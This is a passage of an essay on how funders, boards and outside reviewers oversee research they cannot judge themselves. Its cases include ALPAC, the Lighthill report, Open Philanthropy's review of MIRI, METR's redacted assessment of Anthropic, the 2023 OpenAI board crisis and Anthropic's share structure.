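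Sometimes a funder is better off not knowing about progress. In Li's model, a funder that cannot commit in advance to how it will respond may do harm by acting on good news. A corporate partner with its own laboratory may refuse to see a developer's secret, because if its engineers later made the same discovery independently, it would struggle to prove that they had not copied it. A donor who funds research because the results could be dangerous has no use for a copy of those results.

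A funder may want the information without wanting every other funder to have it. Suppose five investors own a project whose secret is worth $200 million, and each investor who learns the secret adds an independent 5 per cent chance of a leak that destroys its value. Knowing the latest result would improve the decision to continue or stop by $25 million, as in the example at the start. Telling all five would cost about $45 million in expected leaks, more than the information is worth. Telling one would cost $10 million. The five would do best to let one of them see the result and decide for the rest, if that investor can understand it and the other four have reason to trust the decision.

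## Outside experts who judge for the funder

An investor who examines a secret result on behalf of four others has to understand it. If none of the five can, they can hire an expert, as Perón did too late when he appointed the committee that included Balseiro. But the expert is a second agent whom the investors can't properly observe either. They can't tell whether the expert read the notebooks closely, or kept quiet about a serious flaw to spare a friend. A review of research is a credence good, much as progress is, and a funder who could easily judge the review probably wouldn't have needed it.

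### What a reviewer's mistakes cost

Take the earlier $1 billion project, in which an experiment was equally likely to make continuing worth $150 million or minus $50 million. This time the funder has the results but can't interpret them. It asks a reviewer whether they are good or bad, and continues only if the answer is "good". If the reviewer condemns good results with probability h and passes bad ones with probability b, then

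expected value = ½ × (1 − h) × $150 million − ½ × b × $50 million

Continuing without any advice is worth $50 million, so the advice is worth whatever the formula gives above that.

| Reviewer | Value of the advice |
|---|---|
| Always right | $25 million |
| Passes one bad result in five, never condemns a good one | $20 million |
| Condemns one good result in five, never passes a bad one | $10 million |
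| Makes each mistake one time in five | $5 million |
| Makes each mistake one time in four | Nothing |

This funder gains nothing by consulting a reviewer who is right three times in four. Erring toward harshness also costs three times as much as erring toward leniency, because wrongly stopping the project forfeits $150 million and wrongly continuing it loses $50 million. For a project that looked like a poor bet from the start, leniency would probably be the costlier fault.

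The funder doesn't know h or b but can sometimes learn something about them. A reviewer may have a record of past verdicts, although few verdicts on frontier research have had time to be proved right or wrong. The funder can also hire two reviewers. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will be right 94 per cent of the time when they agree. Their agreement may add nothing if they trained in the same laboratory and share its blind spots. Best of all, a reviewer can turn a technical judgement into something a layman can see, as Bancora did by making a Geiger counter respond to an arc with no fusion in it.

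A review is worth little unless it meets four conditions. The reviewer must be able to interpret the evidence (competence), see enough of it (access), have nothing to gain from either verdict (independence), and be free to tell the funder their conclusion and reasons (freedom to report). The same conditions would have applied to the panel that was to verify AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things its evaluators need, and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another, so even a brilliant reviewer can be badly wrong if they see only what the developer selects.

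### ALPAC and the price of a translation

In the 1950s several American agencies began paying for research on translation by computer, mostly from Russian. In April 1964, at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the foundation, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. The committee's report, *Language and Machines*, appeared in 1966.

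The committee was well placed to judge. Its chairman, John Pierce, was an engineer at Bell Laboratories, and its members included linguists, a psychologist, and two people who had worked on machine translation, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. Pierce was not a linguist, as Lehmann complains in *Machine Translation Resurrected*, but other members were. Lehmann had run a translation project of the kind the committee reviewed.

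The report had 34 pages of text and 90 of appendices (Hutchins, 1996). Thirty years later, Hutchins thought that one appendix, an evaluation study by the psychologist John Carroll, had had as much impact as the report itself. Carroll had people rate human and machine translations of the same Russian passages for how intelligible they were and how much information they lost. The committee also compared costs and speeds, and found that the government had no shortage of translators. It concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, and that no useful system was in prospect. It recommended supporting broader research on language and computers, and tools to help human translators.

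An official who knew no linguistics could follow nearly all of this, because the committee had assessed the value of the research's output, which was easier to judge than the quality of the research itself. That method can miss a great deal of progress made before the output improves. Carroll's ratings showed how bad the translations were in the mid-1960s, but the forecast that they would stay bad rested on the committee's own judgement. The forecast has held up fairly well for the projects under review. Good machine translation arrived decades later, largely through methods that learn from huge collections of translated text.

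Accounts differ on how the report affected funding. Lehmann writes that the agencies abruptly cut off funding in response. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science* soon after the report appeared, wrote that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic for four or five years and had already reduced what they were willing to spend. Nelson's contemporary account is more convincing on the timing, though the report may well have turned a decline into a collapse.

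A funder that has already lost faith in the research may want a review partly to justify a decision it has made, so the reviewers have to be independent of the funder as well as the developer. Nothing suggests that the agencies pressed ALPAC for a particular verdict, but its conclusions were unlikely to upset them.

### Lighthill's two months

Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, wanted help deciding which AI research proposals to fund. He asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid dynamics. Lighthill's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the field looked to a lay person who had spent two months reading about it and discussing it with researchers. He wrote that it might help other lay people, such as members of the council, before they studied specialists' reports.

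Lighthill came from outside the field, so he was about as independent as a reviewer can be, but he was not an expert. In effect, the council had hired a more diligent layman. This was sensible if the specialist reports were to follow and carry more weight than his.

Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a middle category of robots and general-purpose programs that was supposed to connect the other two. He thought the first two worth pursuing and the third a failure. His main technical reason was that the possibilities a program must search multiply as a problem grows. With ten possible moves at each step, a program has a million sequences to consider over six steps and a trillion over twelve, so success on a toy problem is weak evidence that the program can solve a real one.

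The council published this survey with comments from four other people in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, defended the middle category as basic research. So did Donald Michie, whose robotics group at Edinburgh had the most to lose. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, thought the work was valuable mainly for what it could teach about the human mind, while the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham was closer to Lighthill's view. A council member could not have settled the argument, but could at least have seen that the experts disagreed about the field's purpose as well as its progress.

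In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford, raised the objection that bears most directly on competence. He argued that Lighthill's three categories left out what most people in the field thought they were doing, which was studying how problems can be solved at all, whether by brains or in factories. An outsider can easily misjudge a field by looking only at its usefulness to neighbouring fields. McCarthy also noticed that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. This was a serious fault in a report for lay readers, because the council couldn't ask another expert whether Lighthill had understood the papers that disappointed him.

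Historians usually blame Lighthill's report for a sharp fall in British support for AI that lasted until the early 1980s. Lighthill was largely right that the methods of the day would not scale up, while some specialists who knew far more had promised that they would. A well-read layman may resist a field's enthusiasm better than its members can. But the council's later decisions suggest that it relied on his judgement more than it had reason to, because Lighthill had offered it as preparation for expert advice.

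### Five papers from MIRI

Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, took nearly the opposite approach when it considered supporting MIRI in 2016, two years before MIRI made most of its research private. It found the institute's work "especially difficult to evaluate" and set up a fairly extensive review, in which its technical advisers and outside reviewers assessed five papers and results that MIRI had picked as its best from the previous year or so. All five belonged to Agent Foundations, a programme to develop a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide.

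According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers thought the programme had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other lines of research. They also agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years. A funder who can't assess a proof can still use a conditional judgement like this, because they may have an opinion about the condition and can watch whether it comes true. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so the condition looks much more likely to be met than it did.

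The reviewers were competent and had the papers in front of them, but their independence was more doubtful. MIRI (2016) pointed out that four of the foundation's technical advisers, Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had recently written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a separate research agenda closer to the machine learning of the day. They were therefore comparing MIRI's programme with alternatives that included their own. This needn't imply bad faith, since researchers generally choose an approach because they think it is the best one. A review of papers also couldn't settle all of the disagreement, because MIRI was more pessimistic than its reviewers about making AI safe without new theory.

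Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite its "strong reservations". Its reasons included MIRI's early work in explaining why an AI system's values might diverge from people's, the chance that its research would improve, and the hope of drawing more researchers into the field. Open Philanthropy (2017) then recommended $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of a MIRI paper on how a reasoner should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. At least one of the foundation's close advisers rated the reviewer as outstanding. The foundation was relying on one expert's opinion of another, which is often the best a non-expert can do.

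The foundation published its criticisms, though it let MIRI's staff read the page first, and MIRI replied in public. Donors who disagreed with the grant could see why the foundation had made it.

### METR inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. It did so by agreement with the company, and no funder commissioned the work. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks.

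They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal figures on training, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on the company's records of what they could do.

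Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

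METR also guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers did not agree on a figure, and one thought hiring had mattered most. In informal polls, they put their personal speed-up at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on something they couldn't see, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

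METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this argument without endorsing it. Anthropic's worry is reasonable, since a chart of which changes in training had worked would be very valuable to a competitor, but Anthropic alone decided how much of the evidence was commercially sensitive.

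The assessment's effect on funding is hard to see. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold, but did not say that METR had changed its mind. Nobody has shown that the assessment changed what investors were willing to pay.

### Desks inside the company

Shortly before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in which six METR staff serve as embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They have desks and company equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

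Reviewers who rely on requests can ask only for documents they know about. A reviewer embedded in the developer's offices may also overhear that an important experiment failed. METR had said that the methods used in an earlier review of Anthropic would not withstand a developer that tried to game them, and a permanent presence should make gaming harder.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written after Anthropic proposed the idea but before it took effect. Bank examiners have government authority, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a building with staff from AI laboratories. Free use of the models is worth money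 even if METR refuses cash. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works at Anthropic.

Some of this is conjecture, particularly the suggestion that a $10 million grant from another organisation's programme was really meant for METR. The objection about power is much stronger, because an evaluator who can be dismissed has to consider how a report might affect their future access, even if nobody mentions it.

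METR's published work gives some evidence to the contrary. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to support much of a conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had since appeared. A reviewer eager to please would probably not have published these criticisms. METR also depends less on any one company than Gyges implies. It has tested OpenAI's systems too, and its *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

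That money could create a different bias. Donors who worry about runaway AI research pay METR partly to look for it, so METR might gain from finding it. But this result seems to have surprised METR's team, who Mowshowitz notes had not expected substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that they found what they were hoping to find.

### What a verdict without its evidence can tell a reader

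A prospective shareholder who reads the public assessment knows METR's conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. How far the conclusion should move such a reader depends on

odds after the verdict = odds before × (chance of this verdict if true ÷ chance of this verdict if false)

Suppose two investors each think there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled, and METR then reports that it has. The first investor trusts METR, and thinks it would report a doubling 80 per cent of the time if one had happened and 20 per cent of the time if not. That investor should now be 80 per cent confident. The second thinks METR tends to see acceleration whether or not it has happened, and puts the two chances at 60 and 50 per cent. That investor should be about 55 per cent confident. If the evidence were public, each could pay an expert to go through it, but without it they can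 argue only about how reliable METR is.

They can still tell that Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing a conclusion less reassuring than the company's own August risk report, and they know roughly where the gaps are. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to make public.

The redacted evidence may have persuaded METR's team, but it might not persuade another. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Readers also have to trust METR to have recognized whether a passage was removed to avoid helping a rival or to avoid embarrassing Anthropic.

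Outsiders can still test the reasoning that remains. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up and puts the share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training. Tadepalli's point is about the computing used for experiments, which a company has good reason to expand when AI gives its researchers more ideas to test. The argument uses a model much like Cotra's, but with slightly more weight on labour:

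rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If Anthropic had doubled both, its progress would have doubled, and computing would account for 45 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Newly hired staff would account for part of the rest. This matters to an investor because a competitor with enough money can also buy computers and hire people. But Tadepalli worked from outside the company, and only someone who has seen the redacted figures on Anthropic's bottlenecks can say how well the model fits.

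A second group with the same access would help more than commentary. If it worked independently and reached a similar figure, readers would no longer have to rely on their opinion of METR. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with the AI company Hugging Face. But these groups will check METR's estimate only if they ask the same question in a comparable way. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as warning that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

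Someone bound to secrecy could also read the full version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand this. A large investor could ask for the same thing privately, at least if it had its own expert to send and no laboratory that might profit from the secrets. Alternatively, Anthropic and METR could let a third party decide which passages to redact, so that Anthropic would have to persuade that party that a detail was dangerous to publish.

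### Rivals, colleagues and future employees

Even experts who don't work for a developer or its competitors may have friends at one of them or hope for a job there. The careers of Open Philanthropy's advisers show how small the field is. Amodei and Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, so ten years after assessing MIRI for a funder, two of the four advisers were developers themselves. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated. A strict rule against personal ties would have disqualified a good share of the competent reviewers in both cases.

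A funder can choose reviewers with no ties, but this tends to produce reviewers like Lighthill, who need two months to learn the basics. It can also accept biased reviewers and allow for the bias. A rival is more likely to condemn good work, and a friend is more likely to pass bad work. If the funder knows which way a reviewer leans, it can learn most from a verdict that goes the other way, such as praise from a competitor or a warning from a former colleague. Criticism from a competitor may be sound, but the funder should ask for reasons that somebody else can check.

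Reviewers who may later work for the developer are harder to allow for, because the funder may not know who is hoping for an offer, and AI companies pay far more than nonprofits do. A reviewer could agree not to work for the developer for two years after the review. That would remove much of the temptation, but it would put off some of the best candidates, because the field has few large employers.

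Funders also sometimes need less of the scarce expertise than they think. Building a frontier model takes rare skills, but any good statistician could check how METR fitted a trend to test scores. ALPAC got its most influential evidence from a psychologist, who needed to know how to measure intelligibility rather than how to program a translation system. A funder can divide a review into parts, give some to people in neighbouring fields, and use insiders only for the rest. It will probably need an insider to help divide the question, and someone with no stake in the answer to check that no important part was left out.

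### The Illinois audits

From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. The law addresses one of Gyges's complaints, because developers can't opt out of the audits as they could with a voluntary arrangement. But it doesn't by itself make the auditors competent or independent. The people able to do the work will come from the same small field, and if each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, lenient auditors may be more likely to be rehired.

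Funders will benefit only if audit results reach them in a usable form. A safety audit will presumably concentrate on whether a developer follows its own safety rules rather than on how well its research is going. The two overlap where a rule depends on what the models can do. An auditor who checks whether a company has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities has to find out how capable its models are, which an investor would also want to know. However, the developer is most likely to want those findings redacted.

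An investor or corporate partner with enough bargaining power can promise confidentiality and make its next payment conditional on seeing the auditor's full report. Someone who owns a few hundred shares can't do this and has to rely on whatever the company makes public.

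## Who decides when the developer knows more

An auditor's full report would help a small shareholder decide whether to keep their shares, but it would not give them any say over the research. Other funders have plenty of say but cannot make much use of it. For example, a ministry may have the right to cancel any experiment in a programme but still approve whatever the programme's scientists propose, because nobody at the ministry can think of anything better.

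*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A funder with formal authority can always overrule the developer. But a funder that knows too little to choose a better project will usually approve the developer's proposal, which gives the developer real authority.

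### When a little oversight does harm

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the funder and the developer face several possible projects that look alike at first. At least one would be so bad that neither wants to choose blindly. Both investigate, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The funder succeeds with probability E and the developer with probability e. The same project is best for both with probability a. Otherwise, the developer's favourite is worth nothing to the funder.

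A funder who has learned the values picks its own favourite, worth B. If only the developer has learned them, the funder approves the developer's favourite, which is worth a × B to it on average. If neither has, nothing happens. Before the cost of learning,

funder's expected gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B

The developer investigates in the hope of getting its own way, so it tries less hard if the funder is likely to overrule it. Suppose the marginal cost of its effort rises in proportion to e, and a developer left entirely alone would be certain to learn the values. Then e = 1 − E. With B = 100 and a = 0.8, the funder can expect the following:

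| Funder learns (E) | Developer learns (e) | Gain from the funder's own choices | Gain from the developer's proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 30 | 39 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 1 | 91 |

A funder who learns the values half the time does worse than one who never learns them, even before paying for the investigation. Oversight helps only when the funder learns them more than three-quarters of the time, which a funder without expertise is unlikely to do.

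A funder can't easily promise not to interfere, because it will want to choose a better project once it knows of one. Aghion and Tirole suggest that being too busy makes the promise believable. Founders know that a venture investor who sits on twelve boards can't look closely at any one company.

The funder could instead sign away its right to decide, but that doesn't always help. In the example with E = 0.5, doing so would lower its expected gain from 70 to 68. A developer who can't be overruled can still follow the funder's suggestions, and these suit the developer well enough that it doesn't work as hard as it might. If the developer valued the funder's favourite only a fifth as much as its own, it would work harder, and signing the right away would raise the funder's expected gain to 77.

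These results assume that the developer cares about getting its way and doesn't respond to pay. They also assume that a funder who learns anything learns everything, which leaves out the half-informed funder who overrules a good proposal by mistake. The two sides' interests must also be fairly close. In this example, a little oversight does harm only if a is above one half, because otherwise the developer's proposals aren't worth enough to protect.

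The model also assumes that nobody knows the right project in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with checking for something both sides recognise as wrong, such as embezzlement, where closer checking makes people behave better. So the model gives a funder a reason to be careful about choosing experiments, but no reason to stop checking the accounts or the truth of the developer's reports.

Giving the developer formal authority can also affect what the funder hears, because it removes the fear of being overruled. If the two sides' interests are far apart, a developer who has that fear will withhold information that would help the funder investigate.

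The model does not include harm to third parties. Suppose the funder's preferred project would earn it 100 and cause 300 of damage to other people, while the developer's would cause none. Everyone else would be better off if the funder stayed ignorant. Aghion and Tirole mention a growing legal view that directors, parent companies and creditors should bear more liability for such damage when they are involved in only a few activities, because they are then more likely to have had real control. Such a rule could also give funders a reason not to examine projects too closely.

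### Polanyi's case for leaving scientists alone

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued against any outside direction of science in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He starts from the fact that no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science. But scientists can judge work close to their own, and colleagues in neighbouring areas can judge work a little further off, so chains of overlapping competence cover all of science.

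Polanyi's example is a set of experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. They seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing far more energy to a metal wire than anyone thought possible. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments but disbelieved and ignored them, and Polanyi thought they missed nothing by doing so. A layman would have seen only an eminent author in a respected journal. This supports the idea that scientists are better judges of science than their funders are, though Polanyi admits that physicists who dismiss a result they can't fault will occasionally be wrong.

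His next premise is that science advances by steps nobody can predict, so the most competent person should choose each one. He compares scientists to people doing an enormous jigsaw puzzle together. Each watches the others and adds a piece when a gap appears. Putting one person in charge would limit the group to what that person could think of. But the people doing the puzzle have to see one another's pieces, which scientists do by publishing. When an AI company keeps its best methods secret, outside scientists can't build on them or check them, and Polanyi relies on mutual checking in place of supervision.

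Polanyi also thought that the practical uses of science were too unpredictable to aim for. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio for a technical use of relativity, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein couldn't have foreseen it when he began, which is Polanyi's main point. But Polanyi and Russell didn't know of this use partly because the bomb was secret, and the people building it worked for a government that had told them what to make.

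Polanyi concludes that "you can kill or mutilate" the advance of science but "cannot shape it". His main evidence is the Royal Society's attempt in 1945 and 1946 to list neglected subjects for British universities, which produced vague lists and had almost no effect. The failure of one half-hearted committee doesn't prove that every attempt will fail. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but would moderate his conclusions, which seems right. Polanyi himself set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, and most frontier AI research is industrial.

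### Guston's case for checking them

David Guston, a scholar of science policy, starts from the same gap in knowledge but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He points out in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000) that a government that knows less than its researchers may choose the wrong ones and not notice if those it chooses shirk or cheat.

According to Guston, American policy after the Second World War dealt with this asymmetry mostly through trust. Officials assumed that scientists would police their own honesty and that basic research would produce economic benefits without much help. Both assumptions became harder to sustain from the late 1970s. The president of the National Academy of Sciences assured Congress that scientists handled misconduct in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode", but more cases emerged, and the National Institutes of Health eventually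 set up an office to oversee investigations. Meanwhile, Congress was worried about a weak economy and gave universities and researchers rights to profit from their inventions.

Guston's last premise is that monitoring and incentives can work where trust didn't, if bodies that include both scientists and non-scientists run them. He calls these bodies boundary organizations. The misconduct office, for example, reassures politicians that somebody is checking, so they have less reason to meddle in laboratories themselves.

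The scandals are good evidence that self-policing wasn't reliable, although they don't show how common misconduct was. Guston has weaker evidence that the new bodies work. He shows why Congress wanted them, but not that research became more honest or more useful, and he concedes that counting patents and licences is too narrow a measure of what research achieves. The abstract of his earlier *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* states that treating science as a problem of delegation threatens none of science's values, including autonomy. That may be true of the theory, but politicians can use oversight to punish scientists. After the firing of the National Science Board, which oversees a large American funding agency, an essay listed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Perspectives on Science’s “Social Contract”* asked how to protect research from partisan meddling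 while keeping it accountable.

The two arguments are largely compatible. Polanyi objects mainly to outsiders choosing experiments, while Guston wants them to check that scientists are honest about the work they have done. A funder can check honesty without choosing experiments, and Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that it often should. The arguments conflict mainly over usefulness, because a funder that pays only for research with visible benefits is choosing the direction of research, even if it never mentions a particular experiment.

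### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors had no seats on it. A commenter on the 2024 post *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* recalls that OpenAI had told investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

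Some of the directors' reasons came out later. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another of the four, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2025 about a 52-page memorandum he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in it had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

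The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's removal for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors.

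Both accounts come from interested parties. Toner had lost the dispute, and OpenAI, with Altman back in charge, published a summary rather than the full findings. The accounts could also both be true, since a board can lose confidence in a chief executive's reports without finding that he concealed any particular danger.

One of the directors, Sutskever, understood the technology as well as almost anyone. But the dispute was about what Altman had told people, and a chief scientist has no special skill at judging that. Sutskever had to rely largely on what a colleague passed on. A layman could have assessed Toner's claim about the startup fund from a few documents.

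The directors' greater weakness was that they did not share their evidence with the employees and investors whose cooperation they needed. Both groups heard a serious accusation with almost no detail, so they had little reason to believe it. The employees had worked with Altman and mostly sided with him. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Their letter, which even Sutskever signed, is therefore poor evidence of whether Altman was candid. It does show that the employees had real authority, because they knew how to build the models and could do it somewhere else.

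Microsoft had no formal power over the decision and heard about it only shortly before the public did. But it could credibly threaten to hire the staff and rebuild OpenAI's products, according to a comment on the same 2024 post, and OpenAI might also have hesitated to put future funding at risk. Microsoft used this power effectively, but nothing suggests it knew whether the board's accusation was true. If it had seen the evidence, it might have supported Altman's return only after an independent inquiry, or only on the condition of better reporting to the board. It might also have acted the same way, because it needed OpenAI's staff to keep working.

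Polanyi's argument does little to support the employees. They were the most competent judges of how to train a model, but not of whether the board had been told the truth. Guston's argument fits better. The board was supposed to monitor the chief executive but seems to have depended on him for much of its information. Regular private meetings with senior staff would have been an easy improvement and required no knowledge of neural networks. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which gave it more access but no formal authority, and gave up the seat in July 2024.

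### Anthropic's founders and shareholders

Three years later, Anthropic offered the public a stake in its research but very little control over it. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of share.

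| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, 49.9% in total at most | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
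| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes. The seven founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah, who have already appeared here in other roles. The founders' combined economic stake is about 10 per cent of the company, according to figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company and the same 50.1 per cent of the votes.

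The founders are unusual among people who control a research company because they have both formal authority and the knowledge to use it. But they are the developers, so the shareholders, as funders, have signed their authority away.

Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that such a developer has no reason to keep information from its funders, since they can't use it to overrule the developer. Anthropic nevertheless redacted most of METR's best evidence, saying it was worried about competitors. The model doesn't include competitors, and a company can't tell millions of shareholders something without its competitors learning it too. So giving the founders secure control removes one motive for secrecy, but the worry about competitors remains and may be the stronger motive.

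Some evidence suggests that investors do well out of such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Insulated founders may make better decisions, or founders may be able to demand extra votes only when investors are already desperate to buy. Ritter's comparison can't separate these explanations.

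### What the trustees can judge

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make sure Anthropic balances profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The prospectus describes its trustees as financially disinterested, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four of the five seats are filled. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

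None of the trustees made a career in AI research. Stubbs could probably follow much of METR's statistical evidence, and Bernanke has made large decisions from uncertain forecasts. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. I think this is slightly too strong, because trustees who can't judge the research can still choose directors who can, or who are at least used to questioning researchers. In April 2026 they chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, who has presumably had to decide whether to continue many projects he could not have carried out himself.

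Choosing directors is also the trust's main power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, so beyond appointments it can mostly only advise. If the trustees had suspected in August that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating, they could have asked questions and urged the company to publish the uncertainty. If that failed, they could have started replacing directors, but that would have been a drastic response to one misleading sentence.

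To go that far, the trustees would need evidence that persuaded other people too. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, Anthropic's rules give them something like the power that OpenAI's employees exercised by threatening to leave. A trust that acted on private suspicions could lose much as OpenAI's board did. It would be in a stronger position if its trustees could read METR's unredacted findings and talk to the embedded evaluators without going through management. The trustees have no shares and no rival laboratory, so showing them the secrets would carry little commercial risk.

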